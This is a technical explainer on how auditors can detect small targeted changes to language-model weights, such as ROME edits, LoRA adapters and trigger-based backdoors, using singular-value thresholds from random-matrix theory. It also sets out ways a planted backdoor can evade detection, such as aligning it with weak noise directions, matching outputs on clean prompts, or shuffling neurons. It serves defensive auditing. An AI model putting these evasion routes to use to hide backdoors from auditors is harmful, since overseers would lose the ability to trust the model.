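# Detecting small targeted changes to trained neural networks from their weights, activations and outputs

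## What counts as a small targeted change, and what an auditor can examine

A trained neural network is stored as a long list of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the file can change some of them. A small targeted change is one made to give the network a particular behaviour, such as getting a single fact wrong or responding in a certain way only to a secret phrase. An auditor can look for evidence of such a change in the weights, in the activations (the numbers computed inside the network while it runs) or in the outputs.

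The problem arises mostly with language models whose weights are public. Third parties download such a model, train it a little further on their own data (fine-tuning), and upload the result for others to build on. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that this gives attackers an opportunity, because the people who put the model into products did not train it. The suspect model is the network under examination, which someone may have altered. The base model is the trusted network that the suspect model was made from.

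### Weight matrices and the residual stream

Nearly all the weights of a language model are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A matrix turns one list of numbers (a vector) into another. Each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers, with entries of the matrix as the weights. A model with seven billion weights has a couple of hundred matrices.

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and give each token a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each part as taking its input from the vector through one matrix and adding its result back through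 another. It calls the running sum the residual stream.

The matrices of a layer therefore fall into two groups, which Petrowitsch and colleagues call readers and writers. Readers multiply the residual stream as it enters the layer. They include attention's query, key and value matrices and, in many recent models, the MLP's gate and up matrices. Each layer has only two writers, the attention output matrix and the MLP's down matrix, and everything the layer adds to the residual stream comes through them. The MLP's hidden units, or neurons, sit between its readers and its writer. Each neuron has one row in each of the MLP's readers and one column in its writer, and that column is the direction the neuron adds to the stream when active.

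Changing a reader alters what a layer responds to, while changing a writer alters what the layer contributes. A secret phrase should therefore show up first in the readers, and the behaviour it triggers should show up in the writers.

### Singular values, rank and stable rank

The matrix with rows (6, 8) and (4, −3) turns the input (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, into the output (10, 0). No other input of length 1 produces a longer output. The input (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the first, produces (0, 5). The matrix is completely described by these two input directions, the output direction it sends each one to, and the factors of ten and five by which it stretches them.

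Every matrix has a description like this, called its singular value decomposition. The stretching factors, here 10 and 5, are the singular values. The input directions are the right singular vectors, and the output directions are the left singular vectors. In symbols, W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where each σ is a singular value, each u is an output direction written as a column, and each vᵀ is an input direction written as a row.

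The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, which is 2 in the example. The Frobenius norm measures the matrix's total size and is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2020) gives an equivalent formula that uses the squared singular values instead of the squared entries. In the example, the squared entries (36 + 64 + 16 + 9) and the squared singular values (100 + 25) both sum to 125.

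If the second row is instead (3, 4), the squares still add up to 125, but the second row is half the first, so the matrix responds to only one input direction and has rank 1. Changing the 4 to 4.01 raises the rank to 2, although the new singular value is only about 0.005. Rank is therefore useless on real weights, because rounding alone will push it to the maximum. Stable rank avoids this problem. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) defines it as the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value, and notes that it lies between 1 and the ordinary rank and varies continuously with the matrix. The first example has stable rank 125/100 = 1.25. The rank-one matrix has stable rank 1, and changing the 4 to 4.01 leaves it at 1 to six decimal places. Multiplying a matrix by a constant doesn't change its stable rank, a property that *Stable Rank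 and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) lists among its advantages, so an auditor can use it to compare a faint change with a strong one.

These measures apply both to the suspect model's own matrices and to the weight difference ΔW, which is the suspect's matrix minus the base model's matrix at the same place. A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. A rank-one change to it is one column times one row, so 4096 + 4096 = 8,192 numbers describe it. The change will usually alter all 16.8 million entries slightly, and no single entry need look odd. But the change is unusually concentrated in one direction, and singular values measure that concentration. Without the base model for comparison, an auditor can detect the direction in the suspect's matrix only if the change is above the detection threshold, because a weaker change produces no singular value clearly larger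 than the rest.

### The kinds of change

The smallest deliberate edit in common use changes one fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which can make a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. ROME changes only the MLP output matrix in one middle layer, by adding a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row. Roughly, the row responds to the model's internal representation of the Space Needle, and the column supplies the new answer. On a test set of 10,000 facts, the edited model, GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion weights, gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this rank-one form as a clue to which layer somebody has edited.

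Adapters are the next larger kind of change. In *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), the trainer freezes the base matrix and learns a separate low-rank matrix to add to it, stored as the product of a tall thin matrix B and a short wide matrix A. The number of values stored is the rank times the sum of the input and output widths (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). At rank 8, with both widths 4096, that is 65,536 values, about 0.4% of the number in the base matrix. Hu and colleagues found that rank one or two can be enough in GPT-3, where the full rank is 12,288. If the adapter comes as its own file, the auditor can get ΔW directly from it. If the trainer adds BA to the base weights and ships only the sum, the auditor needs the base model to recover ΔW.

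A narrow full fine-tune can change every weight, but its training data covers only one subject or habit. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one of their models on 2,400 examples, with three passes over the data. This procedure doesn't force the weight change ΔW to have low rank, but ΔW may still be concentrated in a few directions. Stable rank measures how concentrated it is.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger; otherwise the model acts normally. An attacker can install one through an adapter or a full fine-tune. In the worked example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), a small model answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. When the words "Quartz ledger:" come before the question, it agrees with whatever the user suggested. A trigger can also be a topic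 rather than a fixed string. Petrowitsch and colleagues deliberately gave their test models known hidden behaviours, and one of these models brings up whales whenever the prompt concerns classical music. An auditor who tries inputs at random might discover the whale behaviour, but the chance of typing "Quartz ledger:" is negligible.

The last kind of change alters one neuron or a few entries, and it can do severe damage. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed a few entries that earlier work had identified as critical. In OLMo-7B, this raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 9.59 to 42,024. All five models with known critical entries collapsed this way. In five other models, the researchers chose entries by size alone, and zeroing them had no measurable effect. *The Achilles' Heel of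 LLMs* (2025) reports a similar collapse in a 72-billion-weight model when three of its more than 1.1 billion neurons were silenced.

Anyone who runs a wrecked model will notice the damage, so a covert change needs a more specific effect. The evidence that changing a single neuron can produce one is weaker. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) describes a neuron in Qwen3-4B that switches the model from English to Chinese on 12 of 12 prompts, but the experiment pushed the neuron's activation while the model ran and did not change the weights. Scattered weight entries look more promising for an attacker. When Subramanian and colleagues trained 4,096 randomly chosen entries in the MLP writers of OLMo-1B and froze everything else, accuracy on a science quiz rose from about 61% to 64%, so a very sparse change can store something the model has learned.

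Sparse and low-rank are different properties. A change to one entry or one neuron's column has rank one, but a change to a few hundred entries in different rows and columns can have a rank in the hundreds. A search for a few strong directions could miss such a change.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

An auditor may want to know whether a network has changed, whether the change was planted or ordinary, and what effect it has. A method that works for one of these questions may not work for the next. For example, it could always detect whether a network has changed but fail to distinguish planted changes from ordinary ones.

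An auditor who has the base model can check whether the weights have changed by subtracting the two sets of weights and looking for any nonzero entry in the difference, ΔW. This result is seldom useful, because every fine-tune changes the weights and most fine-tunes are harmless. The weights can even change when behaviour does not. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate every matrix that touches the residual stream without changing the model's behaviour.

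Apparent detections fail on the second question. Petrowitsch and colleagues developed a method that ranks the whole vocabulary by how strongly each token excites the changes in the readers. Where the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data, the trigger ranked first or second, but it ranked just as high in the controls they had trained for each backdoor on the same prompts, trigger included, with normal answers. The method had found what the fine-tune taught the model to read, and a harmless fine-tune containing an odd phrase also teaches the model to read that phrase.

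Auditors cannot infer the intention behind an edit from any statistic of the weights. Editing a model to place the Space Needle in Paris and editing it to correct an out-of-date head of state apply the same operation to the same kind of matrix. In practice, auditors therefore have to define "planted" by something they can measure, such as a departure from ordinary fine-tunes of the same base model.

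That comparison needs a null, the distribution a test statistic has when the change being looked for is absent. A difference of zero is the right null for testing whether anything changed, but testing whether the change was planted requires a null drawn from ordinary fine-tunes, which resemble one another more than one might expect. Khilar scored every token by how strongly ΔW acts on it in two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one base model, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.78. A raw score therefore mostly reflects the base model. To correct for this, Khilar computes the mean and spread of each token's score across pairs of clean fine-tunes and measures how far the suspect's score lies above that mean; without this step, the method recovered nothing.

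The false positive rate is the share of cases without the change that a test flags anyway. It rises quickly when a test covers many candidates. In a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, a cutoff that one token in a thousand passes by chance will flag about 49 tokens in a clean model. Few studies have enough clean models to estimate the rate precisely. Khilar's best detector flagged none of six, but a detector that flags a third of all clean models would also flag none of six about one time in eleven.

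Answering the third question, what the change does, requires turning directions into words, usually with the logit lens. A transformer's last step is to rescale the residual stream and multiply it by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies this step to a vector from the middle of the network and sorts the tokens by score. The left singular vectors of a writer's ΔW are directions in the residual stream, so the lens can decode them. For the model that brings up whales, one hopes to see "whale" near the top of some list. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so Petrowitsch and colleagues decode both the vector and its negative. The lens relies on the remaining layers passing the direction through unchanged, which holds near the output but often fails in earlier layers.

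Even a good result may reveal only part of the change. Khilar's method, applied to the "Quartz ledger:" model, returns the token "ledger" but not what the phrase switches on, while a list headed by "whale" leaves the trigger unknown.

### What the auditor has access to

Which of these questions an auditor can attempt depends on what is on the table.

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can compute |
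| --- | --- |
| Suspect weights only | Singular values and other statistics of the suspect's matrices, to set against theory or against the model's other layers |
| Suspect and base weights | ΔW for every matrix, with its singular values and directions |
| Suspect, base and several known-clean fine-tunes of that base | The same, plus a null for ordinary fine-tuning |
| Both models running, with activations visible | Differences in the residual stream when both models process the same text |
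| Outputs only | Differences in next-token probabilities or in the text the models produce |

The first three cases never require running the suspect model. Anyone who has the weights could run it, but Khilar considers that a risk because the model might do something unwanted on an input nobody has anticipated. Khilar's auditor runs only the base model and needs about five clean fine-tunes, which don't have to share the suspect's task. All the experiments behind that figure used small models, none much above a billion weights.

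An auditor can compare activations or outputs with little more than ordinary text. In tests by Petrowitsch and colleagues, the activation method averages the difference between the two models' activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 texts, and the output method compares next-token scores at the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts. Neither method needs the trigger, but both work only if the backdoor also changes the activations or outputs on text without the trigger.

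More access does not always make detection more likely. In the same study, after the backdoored models were trained to match the base model on clean prompts, the activation and output methods largely failed to detect the backdoor, while the methods based on ΔW were mostly unaffected. Shuffling the order of the MLP's neurons, which does not change what the model computes, hid the backdoor from the weight-based methods, but the activation and output methods still worked.

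## How strong a low-rank change must be to stand out from random noise

An auditor who has only the suspect model's weights sees the sum of the ordinary weights and any planted change, so a weak change is hidden. Random-matrix theory gives the strength at which a low-rank change becomes visible when the rest of the matrix is noise.

The idealised model is a matrix with p rows and q columns, formed by adding a rank-one change βuvᵀ to random noise. The noise entries are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The output direction u and input direction v both have length 1, and β is the strength of the change (its only nonzero singular value). The auditor sees only the sum and doesn't know u, v or β. The noise can represent the base model's own weights or, if the auditor has the base model, the diffuse part of the weight difference. Trained weights are not independent noise, so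 results from this model are a reference point for real matrices, which may behave differently.

### The singular values of pure noise

The entries of a large noise matrix are random, but its singular values look almost the same every time. They fill a continuous range, the bulk, and the Marchenko–Pastur law describes how densely they fill it. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for nonnull complex sample covariance matrices*, state the law for covariance matrices, and taking square roots turns it into a law for singular values. If p is no larger than q, the bulk runs from s₋ = σ(√q − √p) to s₊ = σ(√p + √q), and the density of singular values at a point s is

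√((s₊² − s²)(s² − s₋²)) / (πpσ²s).

As the matrix grows, the largest singular value of pure noise settles at the upper edge s₊.

For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, the lower edge is zero and the upper edge is σ(64 + 64) = 128σ. The density has the shape of a quarter circle, highest at zero and falling to zero at 128σ. Half of the singular values are below about 52σ. The squared Frobenius norm is about 4096²σ², so the root-mean-square singular value is about 64σ.

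### The threshold and the outlier above it

Now add the rank-one change and let its strength β grow from zero. The largest singular value stays at the edge of the bulk until β reaches

σ(pq)^(1/4).

Above this detection threshold, one singular value separates from the bulk. Mathematicians call this the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. They considered M samples of N variables, with variance 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is ℓ. The largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix separates from the others only if ℓ is greater than 1 + √(N/M). The excess variance summed over all samples, M(ℓ − 1), corresponds to β²/σ², so the condition becomes β² > σ²√(NM), which is the same threshold. Baik and colleagues proved their result for complex-valued data and conjectured that real-valued data have the same critical value. *Limits of spiked random matrices II*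 (Bloemendal and Virág, 2016) settled the real-valued case, which is the one an auditor needs.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations of large rectangular random matrices*, treat the auditor's problem directly, with a low-rank change added to a rectangular noise matrix. Their theorem allows any noise whose singular values settle into a fixed distribution with a definite edge. For independent entries, Forner, Maloney and Rosenow (2025), in *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers*, give the outlier's position in closed form. In terms of p, q and σ, it is

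√((β² + pσ²)(β² + qσ²)) / β.

At the threshold, the outlier equals σ(√p + √q), which is the edge itself, so it emerges without a jump. It is always larger than β because the noise adds to the stretching. An auditor who uses the outlier as the strength of the change will therefore overestimate it. Solving the formula for β corrects for this.

The outlier comes with a pair of singular vectors, which ideally would point along u and v. The squared overlap, the square of the dot product between the observed vector and the planted one, measures how closely they do. It is 1 if the two lie along the same line and 0 if they are at right angles. Putting the Marchenko–Pastur law into the theorem of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi gives

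(β⁴ − pqσ⁴) / (β²(β² + pσ²)) for u, and (β⁴ − pqσ⁴) / (β²(β² + qσ²)) for v.

Both squared overlaps are zero at the threshold and approach 1 as β grows. When p and q differ, the shorter vector is recovered more accurately. For an MLP writer with 4,096 outputs and 16,384 inputs, the noise edge is 192σ and the threshold is about 91σ. A change at twice the threshold produces an outlier near 235σ, with a squared overlap of 0.83 for the output direction and 0.63 for the input direction. An auditor can therefore estimate what the change adds to the residual stream more accurately here than what triggers it.

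These results require the change to be independent of the noise. For Gaussian noise, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi point out that u and v can then be any fixed directions. But an attacker who can see the base weights could choose u and v to match the noise's weakest pair of singular vectors. In a square matrix, that pair's singular value is near zero, and the change raises it to about β. The raised value stays inside the bulk until β reaches the edge, which is twice the usual threshold. The attacker then has no control over which inputs and outputs the change connects.

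### Why weak changes leave no outlier

Baik and colleagues wrote that their critical value came from the details of the computation and that they had no intuitive reason for it yet. The equation that Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi derive for the outlier's position offers one. For a square matrix, a number z above the edge is a singular value of the combined matrix if

the average of z/(z² − t²) over all the noise's singular values t equals 1/β.

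A plain average appears because u and v are unrelated to the noise's singular vectors and so overlap about equally with all of them.

The average falls as z moves up from the bulk, so outside the bulk it is largest at the edge, where it equals 1/(σ√n) for an n by n matrix. If β is less than σ√n, then 1/β exceeds this maximum, so the equation has no solution and there is no outlier.

This argument works only because the average stays finite at the edge, even though a term with t close to z is very large. The average stays finite because noise has few singular values near its edge, where their density falls to zero like the square root of the distance to the edge. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that if the density did not fall to zero there, the threshold would be zero, so even a very weak change would produce an outlier.

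The largest singular value is the greatest length the matrix can give an input of length 1, so the change and the noise can also be compared by how far they stretch inputs. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix with β = 128σ, the input v comes out as 128σ along u plus a random vector of length about 64σ. The two are almost at right angles, so the total length is about 143σ, more than the 128σ that noise alone can reach. Mixing v with a small part along directions the noise also stretches strongly increases the length further, up to 160σ for the best mixture. When β is below 64σ, no mixture containing a substantial amount of v is stretched more than the input that the noise stretches most.

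### The 4096 by 4096 case

At the threshold of 64σ, the squared norm of the change is 4096σ², which is 1/4096 of the squared norm of the noise. If the change is spread evenly, it alters each entry by only σ/64. About 1,600 of the noise's singular values exceed 64σ. The change can still produce the largest singular value in the matrix, because in the square case a change of strength β produces an outlier at β + 4096σ²/β, and the two terms are equal when β = 64σ.

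| Strength of the change | Largest singular value | Squared overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64σ or less | 128σ (the edge) | 0 |
| 70σ | 128.5σ | 0.16 |
| 80σ | 131.2σ | 0.36 |
| 96σ | 138.7σ | 0.56 |
| 128σ | 160σ | 0.75 |
| 256σ | 272σ | 0.94 |

As the planted change gets stronger, the overlap between the outlier's singular vector and the planted direction grows much faster than the gap between the outlier and the edge of the noise. At 80σ, the outlier is only 2.5% above the edge and easy to miss in a histogram. But the squared overlap is 0.36, so the singular vector has a dot product of 0.6 with the planted direction, whereas two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.016. It is therefore worth applying the logit lens even to an outlier barely above the edge, if the matrix writes to the residual stream.

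Larger matrices reveal proportionally smaller changes. The share of squared norm needed at the threshold is 1/√(pq), so doubling both dimensions halves it.

### The null for the largest singular value

The largest singular value of pure noise varies around the edge, and the auditor needs to know by how much. For large matrices of real-valued noise, this variation follows the Tracy–Widom law, a slightly lopsided bell curve, which is the null distribution for a test based on the largest value. Baik and colleagues give the scale of the variation and note that the result holds for a broad class of independent entries, not just Gaussian ones.

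For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, one unit on the Tracy–Widom scale is about 0.16σ. The Tracy–Widom distribution has a mean of −1.21 units and a standard deviation of 1.27, so the largest singular value of a pure noise matrix averages about 127.8σ, with a standard deviation of about 0.2σ. It exceeds 2.02 units, or about 128.3σ, in 1% of such matrices. According to the outlier formula, a change needs a strength of about 69σ to raise the largest singular value to that cutoff.

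Testing 200 such matrices at a 1% cutoff would produce about two false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm across all 200 at 5%, the auditor has to raise the cutoff to about four units, or 128.6σ. A change then needs a strength of about 71σ to stand out. The correction is small because the upper tail of the Tracy–Widom law falls off very quickly.

The auditor needs an accurate value for σ. An error of 1% moves the calculated edge by 1.28σ, which is several times the natural variation of the largest singular value. If every entry has the same σ, the auditor can estimate it from the matrix's 16.8 million entries to about 0.02%, which is accurate enough.

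The transition is also less abrupt in a finite matrix than the limiting formulas suggest. Bloemendal and Virág describe a window around the threshold in which the distribution of the largest value gradually moves away from the Tracy–Widom law. At this size, the window covers strengths of roughly 61σ to 67σ. Its relative width shrinks slowly as matrices get larger, and a square matrix needs eight times as many rows and columns to halve it.

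### Changes confined to one entry or one row

The threshold of 64σ is high because the auditor knows nothing about u and v. An auditor who knew both could multiply the matrix by uᵀ on the left and v on the right. The result would be β plus noise with standard deviation σ, so a strength of 4σ or 5σ would stand out. The threshold for a change to one entry or one row is between these two, because the auditor can check every place where the change might be. The figures for these scans come from calculations for Gaussian noise in a 4096 by 4096 matrix, not from experiments.

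A change of size β to a single entry has strength β. A Gaussian number lies more than 6σ from zero about twice in a billion draws, so a clean matrix with 16.8 million entries has about a 3% chance of containing any entry that large. An auditor who looks for entries beyond 6σ will catch a change of 6σ about half the time, since the entry's original value may add to the change or partly cancel it. The same auditor will catch a change of 8σ about 98% of the time.

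Someone might instead change a whole row, such as one neuron's row in an MLP reader. The strength β is then the length of the vector added to the row. The squared length of a clean row averages 4096σ², with a standard deviation of σ²√(2 × 4096), or about 90.5σ², and the change adds about β². For the squared length to be four standard deviations above the mean, β² must be 362σ², so β must be about 19σ. The longest of 4,096 clean rows exceeds that level about one time in five. Reducing the chance of a false alarm to 3%, as with the cutoff for entries, requires a β of about 20σ. The same figures apply to columns, including a neuron's column in the writer.

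Neither change would be detectable from the largest singular value until β exceeded 64σ. For Gaussian noise the threshold is the same in every direction, so confining a change to one place does not make it easier to detect from the spectrum.

An auditor can also scan directions that don't line up with rows or columns, by multiplying the matrix by each input direction in a list of candidates and measuring the length of the output. Khilar's method, which scores tokens by how strongly ΔW acts on them, works this way. With 49,152 candidates and a 3% chance of a false alarm, the strength required for detection is about 21σ if the true input direction is on the list. If the closest candidate has a dot product of only 0.5 with the true direction, the required strength doubles.

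Entry and row scans miss a change spread over the whole matrix. At a strength of 64σ, such a change moves each entry by σ/64 and adds about σ² to each row's squared length, far below the natural variation in both. An auditor who wants to detect both localised and spread-out changes has to run the scans and compute the singular values.

### What remains below the threshold

A change too weak to produce an outlier still affects the singular values slightly. The simplest test for this effect uses the sum of their squares, which is the squared Frobenius norm. The change raises the expected sum by β², while the sum for pure noise has a standard deviation of σ²√(2pq). At the threshold, β² equals σ²√(pq), so the sum rises by 1/√2, or about 0.71, standard deviations. A test with a 5% false positive rate would then detect about 17% of changes. If β were half its threshold value, the test would detect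 about 7%, barely more than the false positive rate. These detection rates don't improve with matrix size when β stays at the same fraction of the threshold.

This test also needs an independent value of σ, accurate to about one part in 6,000 for a 4096 by 4096 matrix. Estimating σ from the suspect matrix would not work, because the estimate would include the effect of the change. Tests based on the shape of the whole spectrum can avoid this requirement, but they also make errors.

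A standard argument shows that no test can avoid errors here. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and the change is equally likely to point in any direction. The best test uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability density of the observed matrix with the change present divided by its density without the change. If the average square of this ratio under pure noise stays bounded as the matrix grows, no test can separate the two cases perfectly.

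Calculating that average involves two independent random choices of the directions, (u, v) and (u′, v′). It equals the average of

exp((β²/σ²)(u·u′)(v·v′)).

In large dimensions the two dot products behave like independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviations 1/√p and 1/√q. The average then works out to

1 / √(1 − (β/β*)⁴), where β* = σ(pq)^(1/4).

This is finite for every β below β* and infinite at β* itself, so a calculation that doesn't involve outliers gives the same threshold. The formula also limits how small the sum of the false positive rate and the rate of missed changes can be. The sum is at least 0.91 at half the threshold and at least 0.58 at nine-tenths of it, compared with 1 for pure guessing. Onatski, Moreira and Hallin proved in 2013 that tests using all the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix beat chance below the threshold but cannot eliminate errors. El Alaoui, Krzakala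 and Jordan proved a corresponding result for symmetric matrices in 2020.

The floor applies to a single matrix and to a change in an unknown direction. Row and entry scans can detect changes below it because they assume that the change is localised. An auditor can also combine evidence across matrices. If an adapter changed 200 matrices, each at half the threshold, the total sum of squares would rise by about 2.5 standard deviations, and a test with a 5% false positive rate would catch the change about 80% of the time. But the auditor would need a very accurate σ for each matrix.

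Close to the threshold, the leading singular vectors can contain information about the change even when no singular value stands out. Bao and Wang (2020), in *Eigenvector distribution in the critical regime of BBP transition*, studied this for complex Hermitian noise matrices, the complex analogue of symmetric matrices. They found that when the change is at the threshold, the dot product between a leading eigenvector and the planted direction is typically of order N^(−1/6) for an N by N matrix, compared with N^(−1/2) for unrelated directions. When N is 4096, these are 1/4 and 1/64, apart from constant factors. Several leading eigenvectors align with the planted direction in this way, including some whose eigenvalues are not outliers, but the alignment disappears well below the threshold. If real rectangular matrices behave similarly, which Bao and Wang did not prove, an auditor should decode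 the top few singular vectors even when the largest singular value looks normal.

### Several directions at once

An adapter usually acts through more than one direction. When the number of directions is fixed and the matrix is very large, each direction has its own outlier and the same threshold applies to all of them. Forner and colleagues studied the case where the number of planted directions, r, is a fixed fraction r/q of the matrix size and all have equal strength. The planted singular values then spread into a band, and a clear gap between this band and the bulk requires a stronger change. When r/q is small, the extra squared strength needed grows as its cube root.

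The cube root makes the effect noticeable even at modest ranks. With 64 equal directions in a 4096 by 4096 matrix, the rank is 1/64 of the dimension, and the cube root of that fraction is 1/4. The leading term of their formula then raises the required strength per direction from 64σ to about 81σ. With eight directions, the required strength is about 73σ. Forner and colleagues confirmed the cube-root rule numerically. These figures are only a rough guide, though, because the directions in real adapters have unequal strengths.

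A planted change must exceed the higher threshold, 81σ, to produce a visible gap between its singular values and the bulk. Between 64σ and 81σ, the planted values should stretch the top of the bulk beyond 128σ without separating from it. An auditor could still detect the change by comparing the largest singular value with the noise edge, but would find no isolated values.

### Uneven noise and abrupt transitions

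Some rows of a real matrix may be noisier than others, which can cause a false alarm on its own. Suppose one row of a clean 4096 by 4096 matrix has entries with standard deviation kσ instead of σ. The extra noise in that row acts as a rank-one change of strength 64σ√(k² − 1). This passes the threshold once k exceeds √2, so a row whose entries are about 41% larger than the rest can produce an outlier. If the row's entries are twice as large, the outlier is near 148σ. The auditor can check for this by first computing row and column norms, then seeing whether the outlier's singular vector is concentrated on a single row.

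When the noise is uneven across the whole matrix, both the edge and the threshold move. *BBP transition and the leading eigenvector of the spiked Wigner model with inhomogeneous noise* (Ferreira and Metz, 2026) derives the new values for symmetric matrices in which the variance of each entry is the product of a random factor for its row and one for its column. The calculations agree with simulated matrices of up to 5,000 rows. When larger factors were more common than smaller ones, widening the spread of the factors raised the edge until the outlier no longer stood out from the noise. Some other uneven noise profiles made the change easier to detect, probably at least partly because they give most rows a low noise level, which lowers the average noise. An auditor who puts a single average σ into the standard formula could therefore set the threshold too high or too low.

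Strongly uneven noise can also make the transition abrupt. In the standard model, the density of singular values falls to zero as the square root of the distance to the edge, and the overlap grows gradually from zero once β passes the threshold. Bocchi, Biroli and colleagues (2026) show in *Discontinuous BBP transitions* that if the density of eigenvalues falls to zero faster than linearly, the overlap jumps to a substantial value at the threshold. One of their two examples is a covariance matrix built from samples weighted very unequally. A weight matrix whose rows have very unequal noise levels takes the same form when multiplied by its own transpose, so this case could arise in an audit, although they did not examine trained weights.

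In finite matrices with this kind of noise, an outlier can appear below the theoretical threshold, and its vector already overlaps clearly with the planted direction. Bocchi and colleagues therefore describe the threshold as a conservative upper bound. This helps the auditor, but the largest eigenvalue of the noise alone also varies much more. When the eigenvalue density falls to zero as the square of the distance to the edge, that variation is on a scale of N^(−1/3) relative to the width of the bulk, instead of the usual N^(−2/3). For N = 4096, that is 1/16 instead of 1/256. The Tracy–Widom cutoffs no longer apply, and results vary strongly from one matrix to another. An auditor with a single suspect matrix can't average over that variation, and would have to simulate noise with the same uneven row levels to learn how large the top singular value normally gets from noise alone.

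## Examining a model's weights without the original

An auditor who has only the suspect model can compute the singular values of each weight matrix and list those above the noise edge. On simulated matrices, this finds any change clearly above the detection threshold. But trained matrices have many singular values above the edge before anyone tampers with them, so one more is weak evidence. The method works best on factual edits made with ROME, which can be strong enough to dominate the matrix they change.

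### Estimating the noise edge

The auditor first needs to estimate the noise level σ. Using the average squared entry gives too high a value, because everything the model has learned adds to that average. The median singular value gives a more reliable estimate, since a few large values barely change it. In a matrix of pure noise, the largest singular value is about 2.48 times the median if the matrix is square, and about 1.57 times if it is four times as wide as it is tall. The auditor multiplies the median by the factor for the matrix's shape, adds a small allowance for the Tracy–Widom variation, and lists every singular value above the result.

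Getting the factor wrong greatly changes the list. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) applied a median-based edge to the attention matrices of 11 transformers. They estimate the noise variance by dividing the median squared singular value by 1 + γ, where γ is the ratio of the longer side to the shorter. For a square matrix, this gives about a third of the true value. With the standard edge formula, that estimate would flag about 31% of the singular values of pure noise. In LLaMA-2-7B they counted an average of 1,519 outliers per query matrix, or 37% of the 4,096 singular values, but most of that count could come from the estimator.

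The flagged query values account for 88% of the sum of squares, while the top 31% would account for about 72% in pure noise. The matrices therefore have real structure, but the count is a poor measure of it. Comparing counts between matrices of different shapes is also risky. LLaMA-3-8B has 1,535 flagged values per query matrix and only 219 per value matrix, which Dewage and colleagues take as a sign that the value matrices have less concentrated structure. But the value matrices are 1024 by 4096, so they have a quarter as many singular values as the query matrices, and the same formula would flag only about 13% of them in pure noise.

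Other methods fit the whole Marchenko–Pastur curve. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) compares two of them on small image classifiers. One matches the middle of the observed spectrum to the middle of the theoretical one, and the other smooths the observed spectrum and fits the curve to the result. In the first layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the first method found 226 outliers among 1,024 singular values and the second found 260. The counts differ by 34, so comparing them would not reveal a single planted outlier.

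### Outliers left by ordinary training

The number of outliers also depends on what the network learned. The same type of network trained on handwritten digits instead of photographs had about 50 outliers in its first layer. Nishikawa and colleagues found 10 or 11 outliers in the large fully connected layers of AlexNet, an older image network. Both image sets have ten classes.

Garrod and Keating (2026) offer an explanation for that match in *Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning*. They analyse an idealised classifier in which the optimiser can freely choose the internal representation of each training example. At the best solution, all examples of a class share one representation, and every row of a weight matrix is a combination of these shared representations. With K classes, the matrix therefore has at most K strong directions. The result assumes that each layer has at least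 as many dimensions as there are classes. A language model breaks that assumption because it in effect chooses among tens of thousands of tokens with only a few thousand dimensions, so the result gives no reason to expect a small, predictable number of outliers there.

Large networks may not have a clear edge. According to work that Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney began in 2018, a layer's spectrum starts as pure noise, then a few outliers separate from the bulk during training, and in large, well-trained networks a heavy tail replaces the bulk. In a heavy tail, the density of squared singular values falls off as a power of their size, without stopping at an edge. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow later tested the power-law claim statistically and rejected it for several image networks. Nishikawa and colleagues chose their three architectures because of that result, so their outlier counts come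 from networks that suit the theory unusually well.

A heavy tail would make the test based on the largest singular value unreliable. Suppose the density of squared singular values falls as the inverse cube of their size, and the largest ones behave like independent draws from that tail. In about half of clean matrices, the largest singular value would exceed the second largest by 20% or more. In pure noise, by contrast, the largest singular value hardly varies from one matrix to the next.

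The scans for single entries and rows can also raise false alarms on real weights. In the query matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, Dewage and colleagues zeroed all 883,337 entries more than four standard deviations from zero, whereas Gaussian entries would have given about 34,000. They also found rows that stand out across layers. In LLaMA-2-7B, the row of the attention output matrix that writes to dimension 1512 of the residual stream is unusually long in all 32 layers. A long row can produce an outlier by itself, so an auditor who finds an outlier should check the same row in the other layers before suspecting a planted change.

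### Whether the bulk is really noise

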